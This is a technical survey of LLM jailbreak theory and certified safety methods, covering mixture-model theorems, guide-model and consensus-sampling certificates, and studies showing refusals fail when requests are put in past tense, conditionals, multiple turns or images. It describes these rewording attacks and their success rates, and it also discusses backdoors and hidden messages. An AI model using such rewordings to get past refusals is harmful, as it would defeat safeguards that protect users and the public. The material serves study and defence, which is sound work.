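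Best-of-$n$ sampling adds only $\ln n / \beta$ sentences to the prompt an attacker needs, which is fewer than three for 16 drafts with $\beta = 1$. Picking the best draft helps only if at least one draft is good. If the ill-behaved component has a weight of 99.9% after the prompt, all 16 drafts come from it 98.4% of the time.

### Measurements on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real network, so Wolf and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model as the well-behaved component and a copy fine-tuned to express a negative behaviour as the other. For one behaviour, agreeableness, the KL divergence between the two models stayed above about 20 nats per sentence. At that rate, a single sentence multiplies the odds by about 485 million.

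Their experiments suggest values of 5 to 20 for $\beta$ and 18 to 30 for $\ln(1/\alpha)$, or a starting weight between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 11 trillion. With any values in those ranges, one to six sentences would offset the starting weight. In a test of the chat model itself, the fitted values implied about three sentences, and the model's answers turned negative at a similar length. A protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence.

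Llama 2 without chat tuning had a $\beta$ of 1 to 2 nats, about a fifth of the chat model's value in the same kind of test. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF might lower $\alpha$ and raise $\beta$, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

These numbers are rough. The behaviours were agreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are quite different from compliance with dangerous requests. The researchers also trained one stand-in specifically to behave differently from the other, so any real components could be much less separated.

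### Is the mixture a fair model of a network?

Wolf and colleagues point out that any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part. But the worse part must also stay bad after every prompt and keep a fixed weight for texts of any length, which is harder to satisfy.

The scattered model from earlier, which fails once in 1,000 answers whatever the prompt, doesn't meet this condition. Suppose each sentence it writes breaks the rule with probability 0.001, regardless of what came before. A component that always breaks the rule could have a weight of at most 0.001 in texts of one sentence, one in a million in texts of two, and $0.001^n$ in texts of $n$, so no fixed weight above zero works for all lengths. The theorem's conclusion is also false for this model, because no prompt raises its failure rate. So a failure rate above zero isn't enough to guarantee that some prompt will cause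 failure. Bad behaviour also has to persist once it has started, and earlier text has to be able to make the model more likely to continue it.

Real models seem to behave somewhat like this. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used Bayes' rule in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* to derive a formula for how a behaviour becomes more probable as examples of it accumulate in the context. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's tuning. Tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, which corresponds to $\alpha$, but had not reduced how readily the model picked the behaviour up from its context.

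Their experiments with small networks show that tuning can, in principle, do more than reweight fixed components. The networks were trained on sequences from five simple random processes and then tuned on sequences from only one. A little tuning mostly changed the priors, but more tuning also damaged what the networks had learned about the other four processes. Larger networks needed more tuning to suppress those four. A good fit to the Bayesian formula also does not prove that a network performs Bayesian inference. On the pretrained networks, a plain logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Bayesian formula, with an error of 0.0268 against 0.0279, although the Bayesian formula was the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%.

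In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a model with two concepts, a target persona and its opposite, to the yes-or-no answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across five personas, the fitted model's predictions for held-out conditions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's probabilities. But each new example in the prompt counted for less than the one before.

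Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that their argument still works if the separation per sentence shrinks, provided the total evidence keeps growing without limit, but the prompts get much longer. If $n$ sentences supply $\sqrt{n}$ nats instead of $n$, offsetting a weight of 1 in 10,000 takes about 85 sentences, and offsetting 1 in 100 million takes about 340. If the total could never exceed 5 nats, a weight of 1 in 10,000 could never rise above 1.5%.

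The context window, which is the longest text a model can read, also limits how much evidence a prompt can contain. This limit helps little in practice, because a window of 1,000 sentences at 1 nat each can offset any weight above about $10^{-434}$. If $n$ sentences supply only $\sqrt{n}$ nats in total, the same window can offset only weights above about 2 in 100 trillion. That threshold is still below the weights that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama 2.

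Developers could impose a shorter limit on prompt length, but that alone wouldn't guarantee safety for every prompt. Such a guarantee needs an upper bound on how much evidence any short prompt can supply. The theorem doesn't provide one, since $\beta$ is a lower bound on the average evidence per sentence.

### Concepts, queries and pretraining

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without the mixture. They split each prompt into a concept (what the request is about) and a query (how it is asked). In "Tell me how to make a cake", the cake recipe is the concept and "Tell me how to" is the query. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query affects only their probabilities. An attacker may change only the query.

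Their first theorem applies a PAC-Bayes bound to pretraining. The loss at a prompt is the total variation distance between the model's distribution of answers and the true distribution that its training text reflects. If harmful requests make up a share $h$ of the source, the average loss on those requests is at most

$$\frac{1}{h}\left(\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right),$$

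where $\hat R$ is the average training loss, $Q$ and $P$ are now the posterior and prior over models, and $n$ is the number of training prompts. Generalization is bad news here, because a model that imitates its training text well also imitates the harmful parts.

Su and colleagues argue that the square root is below 1 for realistic models. They take the KL term to be about equal to the number of parameters, up to a billion, and assume more than 10 billion distinct prompts. With a billion parameters and 10 billion prompts, the square root is about 0.22. But the bound for harmful requests divides this by $h$. They cite an estimate, which they consider far too low, that 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's training data are harmful. If $h$ were 0.2%, the bound would be about 112, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. Even with no training loss, the bound would be informative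 only if harmful requests made up more than 22% of the source. So the theorem doesn't prove at realistic values that pretrained models can write harmful text, though few people doubt that they can.

### The chance that some rewording works

Su and colleagues assume that tuning doesn't eliminate the harmful answers learned in pretraining, and cite experiments that recovered such answers from tuned models. They count an attack as successful if the total probability of harmful answers reaches some threshold $t$, so an attacker needs at most $1/t$ attempts on average. They also assume that rewording the query can move the model's answer distribution a distance $\kappa$ towards the harmful region.

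Suppose there are $m$ possible answers, $H$ of them harmful. For a model drawn at random from those that tuning might produce, the chance that either the direct request or some rewording succeeds is at least

$$1 - g\,\big(1 - \Phi(a + \kappa\sqrt{m-1})\big), \qquad a \approx \frac{H - 1 - (m-1)t}{\sqrt{(m-1)\,t(1-t)}}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The number $g$ measures how strongly tuning concentrates models in the region where no allowed rewording can make them harmful. It is the highest density of tuned models in that region, relative to spreading them evenly over all possible answer distributions.

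With 1,001 possible answers, 101 of them harmful, a threshold of 10% and $\kappa = 0.05$, the attacker's chance is at least $1 - 0.057g$. If tuning spread models evenly, $g$ would be at most 1 and this bound would be at least 94%. But tuning is meant to concentrate models in the safe region, and once $g$ exceeds about 17.5, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. More possible answers make $\Phi$ larger, but they also allow far larger values of $g$.

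The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is therefore too strong. If every tuned model were safe against every allowed rewording, the bound would be vacuous, but the theorem would still hold. The theorem also assumes the attacker's reach $\kappa$. A developer who could prove that rewording hardly changes the answers would show that $\kappa$ is small, and would also have much of an every-prompt guarantee.

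### Changing what the KL penalty preserves

Su and colleagues also trace part of the problem to the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to the reference model even on harmful prompts, where the reference may be unsafe. Their alternative, E-RLHF, replaces the reference answers to a harmful prompt $x$ with those to a safer version of it, $x_s$. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_s)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

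where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model answers the original prompt harmfully 20% of the time and the safer version 1% of the time. If the reward model gives all answers the same score, ordinary RLHF leaves the failure rate at 20%, whereas the optimum of E-RLHF has a rate of 1%. The change helps most where the reward gives no guidance. It still can't guarantee zero, unless the reference model never answers the safer version harmfully.

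In experiments with a version of Mistral 7B, the safer prompts were harmful prompts with an added sentence asking the model to follow ethical standards. They were used only to compute the reference probabilities. Compared with DPO, the modified method reduced the average success rate of 11 kinds of test (ten attacks plus direct requests) from 42.00% to 36.95% on the HarmBench benchmark, and from 28.40% to 20.89% on 100 prompts from AdvBench. It also lowered the score for general helpfulness from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10.

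These results come from the added sentence that did best of four on the same benchmarks, so they may be somewhat optimistic. The weakest sentence made almost no difference on HarmBench and slightly raised the attack success rate on AdvBench. Adding the best sentence to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe than ordinary DPO. E-RLHF seems to improve safety modestly, and more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still succeeded.

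### Traces of the old model after tuning

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) examined whether a tuned model's unsafe answers come from behaviour that tuning left in place. They trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on stronger models' reasoning about safety rules. On many prompts where a tuned model gave an unsafe answer, more than half of eight new answers were safe, so tuning had enabled the models to answer safely, though not reliably.

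They then compared each tuned model with the same model before this training. Unsafe answers tended to be closer to the old model, both in token probabilities and in internal activations. When they generated eight answers and selected the one with activations least like the old model's, attack success fell by 28%, 31% and 35% on three benchmarks. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the reductions were 22%, 35% and 48%. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge also fell by roughly 5% to 11%.

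The link to the old model suggests, but doesn't show, that the old behaviour caused the failures. Selecting by token probabilities worked less well, and after reinforcement learning it made two of the three results worse. For ordinary instruction tuning, selecting by activations changed attack success by less than 3% on every benchmark. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that the effect may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason. Their "base" models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't trace unsafe answers back to pretraining.

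The same training can still make attacks much harder. On a set of harmful requests, it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 68% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter model.

### True on average and false for some prompts

Like the concentrated model from earlier, the mixture can combine a good average with terrible results on particular prompts. Suppose we draw prompts from the model's own distribution $P$ and average the weight of the ill-behaved component after each one. The average is

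$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{P(s)} = \alpha,$$

however long the prompts are. With $\alpha$ at 1 in 10,000, Markov's inequality implies that at most 1 in 5,000 of these prompts can raise the weight to a half. Yet under the theorem's assumptions some prompts raise it as close to 100% as we like. If the ill-behaved component always breaks the rule and the other never does, the model has an average failure rate of 0.01% over this source. It meets no every-prompt guarantee below 100%.

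Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long texts from the ill-behaved component cause failure. But such texts make up only a share $\alpha$ of what the model would write without a prompt, and neither theorem covers how often users send them. If users send them rarely enough, an average guarantee of 0.1% can still hold.

### Models inside larger systems

Apart from the extension to best-of-$n$ sampling, both theorems concern a model with fixed parameters whose answers go directly to the user. Products often add filters that check prompts or answers. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) study filters with a limited computing budget. They call tuning "support-preserving" if every answer that was possible before it remains possible. For all the models and filters they tested, the measured rate of harmful answers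 fell as the budget grew, then levelled off above zero.

This is fairly weak evidence of a permanent floor. Dutt and colleagues identified harmful answers by keywords, which can flag a careful refusal and miss harmful text that lacks the listed words. Preserving support is also a very mild condition, since the scattered model gives every harmful answer some probability but still meets an every-prompt guarantee of 0.1%.

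The filter's possible outputs matter more. A filter that can only choose among drafts has the same weakness as best-of-$n$ sampling. If it can return a fixed refusal instead, the system no longer follows the mixture formula, so the theorem doesn't apply. Certified systems are designed to have a provable guarantee for a defined set of prompts while still answering most harmless ones.

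## Which guarantees can hold for every prompt?

A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt never gives a harmful answer, so the difficulty is in guaranteeing safety for every prompt while still answering ordinary requests. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that, under certain continuity assumptions, no program that rewrites prompts can make every answer safe while keeping the model fully useful. Their theorem doesn't rule out defences that sacrifice some usefulness.

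Certified systems usually make that sacrifice by abstaining, or returning a fixed message instead of an answer. They compare the probability that a model assigned to its answer with a second number that an attacker can't easily raise. That number can come from a model that never reads the prompt, or from several models. A prompt may make one model almost certain to give a harmful answer, but the second number still limits how often the system returns that answer.

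### A guide model that never reads the prompt

A company may want its health chatbot to talk about health and never explain tax fraud. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) offer a guarantee for this case in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*. A large model $L$ answers the prompts. A small guide model $G$, trained only on text about the permitted subject, gives each answer $y$ a probability $G(y)$. Because $G$ does not take the prompt $x$ as input, no prompt can change the probability it gives to a particular answer.

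Their algorithm, VALID, has $L$ write an answer of $N$ tokens and returns it only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the developers choose. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again, and after $T$ failed attempts it abstains. For the resulting system $M$, Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y).$$

The proof has two cases. If the ratio is above the threshold for a prompt $x$, VALID never returns $y$ for that prompt. Otherwise, $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, so each attempt produces $y$ with at most that probability. Since there are at most $T$ attempts, VALID returns $y$ with probability at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$.

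If the guide assigns each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.01, the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-40}$ under the guide. With $k = 3$, the factor $2^{60}$ is about $10^{18}$, so the bound is about $10^{-22}$ times $T$. An attacker can't get around this bound by asking the model to repeat the answer word for word, because $L$ would then produce it with a probability near 1, the ratio would be about $10^{40}$, and VALID would reject it. The answer can be accepted only at prompts where $L$ is extremely unlikely to produce it.

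With $k = 3$, each extra token multiplies the bound by eight times the guide's probability for that token. The bound is therefore vacuous for an answer if the guide's average probability per token is above 1/8. VALID can accept good answers with a lower average, as long as it is at least an eighth of the large model's.

### Three subjects and the price in good answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The large models had about 2 or 8 billion parameters, and the guides had between 34 and 184 million. With a threshold that rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below $10^{-10}$ in all three tests.

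A stricter certificate requires rejecting more good answers. For medical questions, lowering the bound to $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic answer in the test set required rejecting 15% of on-topic answers. Emde and colleagues also tested the model on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, and counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option and VALID accepted the full answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a bound of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with a bound of $10^{-10}$.

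The guide's probabilities don't depend on the prompt, which also has a drawback. The guide gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is how often to file tax returns or how often to shower, although that would be a terrible answer to the second question. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. A medical chatbot could therefore recommend a dangerous dose in ordinary medical language, and VALID might well accept it, because the certificate covers whether an answer stays on the subject, not whether it is harmless.

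### One bad answer and all bad answers

VALID's theorem limits the probability of each answer separately, but a failure rate is the total probability of all the bad answers. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. This is about right for one particular answer. But if a million off-topic answers each have a bound of $10^{-9}$, the bounds add up to 0.1%, which would allow about 315,000 failures a year.

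Simple rewording can produce far more than a million versions. In the 20-token example with $T = 1$, the bound is $0.08^{20}$. If each token had 13 substitutes that the guide considered equally likely, there would be $13^{20}$ versions of the answer, and their bounds would add up to more than 1.

We can also add up the theorem's bounds over all bad answers of length $N$. The probability that the system gives one of these answers is at most $2^{kN}\,T$ times the total probability that the guide gives them. For 20 tokens, $k = 3$ and $T = 1$, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 0.1% requires that total to be below about $10^{-21}$, which is too small to check by sampling from the guide. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable and instead report the highest bound among a finite list of off-topic answers. An answer that isn't on the list could have a higher bound.

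### Consensus among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir's *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proves a bound that covers all bad answers together, even if nobody can recognise them. It is concerned with harms that inspection can miss, such as a message hidden in an image or a weakness planted in computer code.

The system has $k$ models (a new use of the letter), and its developers believe that at least $s$ of them are safe without knowing which ones. In each round, it picks a model at random and has it write an answer $y$. It then computes the probability that every model gives to $y$ at this prompt, and accepts the answer with probability

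$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

If it accepts nothing in $R$ rounds, it abstains.

To prove the bound, consider a single round. The chance that the round proposes $y$ is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the $s$ smallest. This can't exceed the average over any other group of $s$ models, including the $s$ models with the lowest failure rates at this prompt. Adding up over all bad answers, one round returns a bad answer with at most the average failure rate of those $s$ models. Over $R$ rounds,

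$$\text{failure rate} \le R \times \text{average failure rate of the } s \text{ safest models}.$$

The bound has the same form as the one for best-of-$n$ sampling, but here the developers don't have to know which model to trust.

Suppose that $k = 5$, $s = 3$ and $R = 10$, and that three models each fail once in a million answers at some prompt. The failure rate is then at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the other two models do. Suppose those two always give the same harmful answer. Each of the three safe models gives that answer with a probability of at most one in a million. The system would propose it in about 40% of rounds, but would accept at most about 2.5 in a million of those proposals. Picking one of the five models at random and returning its answer would fail 40% of the time.

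With consensus sampling, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 repeats of the request is at most 1%.

### How often the system abstains

The probability of abstaining is exactly $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ is the chance that a round accepts its answer. Kalai and colleagues bound $Z$ using the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives to that answer. In the example with five models, $Z$ is at least a third of the overlap of the three safe ones. If that overlap is 0.3, the system abstains on at most 35% of requests with 10 rounds and 0.5% with 50, but the extra rounds raise the limit on the failure rate to 5 in 100,000. The limit on abstention requires a majority of the models to be safe.

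Two models' long answers tend to overlap very little, even when they mean the same thing. Suppose an answer has a choice of two wordings in each of 20 places, and one model uses the first wording 90% of the time while another uses the second 90% of the time. Their overlap is at most $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.00004, so the theorem would allow the system to abstain on practically every request. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

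In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a made-up credit card number in its images. Consensus sampling never returned such an image. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the rate of images with the hidden number extends to 12%.

### Weaknesses that models share

The theorem compares the system with its safest models at the same prompt, so it gives little protection against a prompt that defeats most of them. Suppose that a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat safety training) works on one of the three safe models above, and that the two hostile models copy its harmful answer exactly. That answer has a probability of about 1 under three models and 0 under two, so the average of the three smallest is a third. The two remaining models refuse, but their refusal has a probability of about 0 under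 the other three, so the system never accepts it. Each round returns the harmful answer a third of the time, so the failure rate after ten rounds is about 98%. The theorem still holds, but its bound is now 333%, which doesn't rule out any failure rate.

Setting $s = 2$ would make the system abstain on this prompt, but two hostile models could then make it abstain on every prompt by assigning zero probability to anything the other models generate.

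Some jailbreaks work on many models, including models from different developers. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method to work better against backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants in a particular model. Different models also make some of the same ordinary mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that when four models from different families agreed on an answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on the mathematics test MATH-500. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge of science and other subjects, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time. These figures measure accuracy rather than safety, but they are a good reason not to assume that models' errors are independent.

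### A version that always answers

In December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposed reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. If all $R$ rounds fail, the system goes back to the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. It returns the one with the largest total probability under the models that favour it most. The bound on the failure rate becomes

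$$R\mu + (1-Z)^R \rho,$$

where $\mu$ is the average failure rate of the safe models and $\rho$ is the failure rate of the final step. The paper treats the second term as negligible, which is reasonable only if the models overlap enough for the number of rounds. With $Z = 0.1$, $R = 10$ and $\rho = 10\%$, it adds 3.5 percentage points to a first term of 0.001%.

In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, abstention fell from 71.8% of requests to zero, and the paper's "safe rate", the share of all requests answered by a safe model, rose from 20.4% to 82.9%. Abstentions therefore lower the safe rate. By subtraction, the share of all requests answered by an unsafe model rose from 7.8% to 17.1%, but the unsafe models' share of answered requests fell from 28% to 17%. Which comparison matters depends on whether a refusal is worse for the user than a bad answer. Neither share is a real failure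 rate, because an unsafe model's answer isn't necessarily harmful and the unsafe models' probabilities were artificial.

### Staying close to a safe model

A system can also fall back on a safe model instead of abstaining. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this to stop a model from copying copyrighted books. The safe model was trained only on openly licensed text, and a more capable "risky" model was trained on much more text. For each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the risky model's among those whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within a budget. The divergences add up over the tokens, so the whole answer's divergence stays within a total budget $K$ for every prompt.

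The strength of this guarantee depends on $K$. The experiments allowed 0.1 to 20 nats per token for up to 200 tokens, which makes $K$ between 20 and 4,000. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage from a novel a probability of 0.1. With $K = 20$, the system can reproduce that passage at most about 4% of the time. With $K = 200$, the limit is about 44%, and above about 460 there is no limit.

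He and colleagues also describe a version that limits the probability ratio instead of its average logarithm. With $K = 20$, no answer can be more than $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the safe model, so the passage's probability stays below $10^{-191}$. For harmful answers, this relative guarantee would ensure a rate of at most 0.1% only if the safe model produced them at most about twice in a trillion answers.

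The measured results are better than the KL bounds suggest. With settings that removed at least 75% of the measured gap in copying, one pair of models scored 0.53 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.09 for the safe model alone. The pair ran about 1.1 times slower than the risky model.

### Guarantees from a checker

Some rules are simple enough for a program to check. In constrained decoding, a checker blocks any token that would make a valid ending impossible. *ChopChop* (2025) calls such a method sound if every text it returns satisfies the constraint. This guarantee holds for any prompt. *AGDecode* (2026) extends the approach to rules about the meaning of computer code and proves that it is sound when the checker is ideal. Real checkers sometimes return "uncertain", so the system may have to verify tokens after generating them.

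These guarantees cover only what the constraint describes. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) notes that a database query can be syntactically valid and still be malicious.

In engineering, a checker can test more than form. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that approves a design only after calculating the relevant quantity from fixed inputs, so the language model can't supply a false figure. The system approved no designs for the 25 impossible goals with either Google's Gemini or Llama 3.3 70B, but it also failed to approve designs for 6 of the 50 achievable goals with Gemini and 17 with Llama.

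No such calculation exists for harmfulness, so developers have to use a learned score. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, set a limit on each answer's harm, as measured by a cost function, and an infinite penalty for exceeding it. If the best strategy for this problem has a finite cost, it stays within the limit with probability one. Their program only approximates that strategy, by searching among sampled continuations. The program kept 91.04% of test answers within the limit with one model and 100% with another that already had safety training. A harmful answer with a low cost score would count as safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

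### Certificates that cover less than every prompt

Several recent certificates cover only some prompts. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute rigorous bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to one given prompt. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, give a guarantee that covers all variants of a prompt within a certain number of changes, so it may not cover a completely rewritten request.

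Other systems can abstain from answering, but they limit only an average error rate. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a panel of medical models that answers only where it can certify a low enough error rate for that group of questions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) allows an attacker to choose the prompts, but it needs feedback on its answers and limits only the long-run error rate, so the first wrong answer to a dangerous question could still get through.

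### Price and scope

Even a system that detected bad answers perfectly would have to abstain quite often. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a minimum abstention rate for systems that can only release or withhold a model's answer. If the model fails on 10% of answers and the target is a 0.1% failure rate among those released, the system has to withhold at least 9.9% of answers. Those could all be bad answers, whereas the 15% that VALID rejected in the medical test were all good ones.

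| System | Limit for every prompt | What it depends on | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emde and colleagues | Probability of each single answer | A guide that finds off-topic answers very improbable | Rejected good answers |
| Kalai and colleagues | Failure rate, relative to the safest models | Enough models that are safe at that prompt | Abstention and several models |
| He and colleagues | Distance from a safe model | The safe model and a small budget | Some loss of quality |
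| *ChopChop* | Form of the answer | A correct checker | No limit on harmful content |

The extra computation varies a lot between methods. VALID's guide is far smaller than the main model, so most of the extra computation comes from repeated attempts. Consensus sampling with five models and ten rounds may require generating ten answers and computing 50 probabilities for one request. It also requires access to those probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

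VALID's guarantee holds however developers tuned the large model, because it depends on the guide. The method works best for a narrow subject. A guide for a general assistant would have to assign a reasonable probability to harmless answers about chemistry, medicine and computer security, but an extremely low probability to harmful answers that use much the same vocabulary. Consensus sampling is not limited to narrow subjects, but it needs several models that are already safe at the new prompt.

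## Do refusals carry over when a request is reworded?

Without a certificate, whether a model refuses a reworded request depends on how far its refusal training generalizes. This training generalizes to some extent, since models refuse many harmful prompts absent from their tuning data. But simple changes of grammar or layout can make the same models comply, and developers who fix one of these gaps learn little about the others.

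### Asking about the past

The best-known test changes the tense of the request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten kinds of harm, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each one into a question about how people had done the thing in the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each request on eight models available in mid-2024, and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer was harmful. They also tested questions about the future. The table shows results for six of the models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

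| Model | Direct request | Past tense, any of 20 | Future tense, any of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The measured success rate depends on the judge. For past-tense requests to GPT-4o, it was 65% with Llama-3 70B as the judge and 73% with a simple rule-based check. With all three judges, the rate was much higher than for direct requests.

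Some questions about the past are legitimate history questions that a model needn't refuse. The two language-model judges compared each answer with the original request, so a general historical account shouldn't count as a failure. The difference between such an account and an answer to the original request matters more for OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on which the attack succeeded 84% and 78% of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of those answers would have been less useful to an attacker.

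The rewording worked on nearly all requests about hacking and fraud, but less often on those about harassment and disinformation, which tend to contain more conspicuous words. Those words may be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. This fits the earlier evidence that models partly learn to react to cues in the text.

### One attempt and 20 attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of 20 succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this to 88% gives $p \approx 10\%$. So the success rate on this test could be 88% even if the model refused nine out of ten attempts.

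With GPT-4o, the first past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests. If every request had the same 57% chance on each independent attempt, 20 attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them, but none succeeded on 12%. The requests must therefore differ a lot in how often rewording works. For example, if attempts succeeded 65% of the time on 88 of 100 requests and never on the other 12, the overall success rate would be 57% after one attempt and 88% after 20.

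To isolate the effect of the wording, we should compare single attempts, which succeeded 1% of the time with the original wording and 57% with the rewording. The 88% success rate over 20 attempts is more relevant to someone who can keep trying. Repetition alone can't explain that rate, because 20 independent tries with an average success rate of 1% would succeed on at most 18% of requests.

### Adding past-tense examples to the training data

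Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the resulting models on the other 50 requests. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless prompts on similar topics.

| Refusals as a share of the tuning data | Past tense, any of 20 | Harmless prompts refused |
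|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The gap closed with only a few hundred examples, but the model that first reached zero also refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. The 2% mixture is arguably the better compromise, and more varied data might improve on it. (With 50 test requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.)

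The test requests were new to the model, but the same program had put both the training and test requests into the past tense, so their wording was similar. The experiment shows that refusals carry over from some past-tense requests to others, but it didn't test any other kind of rewording.

### Commands, questions and conditionals

The direct requests in JailbreakBench are commands and the past-tense versions are questions, so the original study changed both the sentence type and the tense. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, August 2026) tested the two changes separately, using eight grammatical forms of each of the 100 requests on 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Turning a command into a present-tense question raised the attack success rate, and putting the question in the past tense raised it further.

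All 16 models did worst on conditionals, which phrase the request as a hypothetical. Compared with plain commands, conditionals raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries by 15 to 71 percentage points. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and in three model families the gap between conditionals and commands grew with model size.

Klerings and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. In three public post-training collections, 59% to 87% of the prompts they classified as commands or questions were commands, depending on the stage of training. To test this, they fine-tuned three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had no previous safety tuning. One version was trained without safety examples, one with harmful requests only as commands, and one with harmful requests in all eight forms. The table gives the share of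 requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | All eight forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Question, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

The middle column directly measures how far refusals spread by themselves. Training on commands eliminated failures on commands and nearly eliminated them on statements. It reduced failures on past-tense questions by about a third and hardly changed them on conditionals.

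Training on varied data fixed most of this, but failures on plain commands rose from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues attribute the increase partly to the smaller number of harmful commands left in the mixture, and think a larger training set might reduce it. The mixture also included all eight forms in the test, so the last column doesn't show how the model would respond to a form it wasn't trained on.

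### The same request in a different structure

A request's layout can also change while its words stay the same. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) define safety as generalizing over a set of equivalent prompts if a safe answer to one guarantees safe answers to the others. Developers would want this property because a tester could then check one version of each request and skip the rest.

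Researchers tested models from 2023 and 2024 on requests split over several turns of a conversation or put into one or more images. Under their strict criterion, any answer that engaged with the harmful aim counted as a failure. Averaged over the models, single-turn attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time and multi-turn versions 24.1%. Single-image attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time and multi-image attacks 28.4%.

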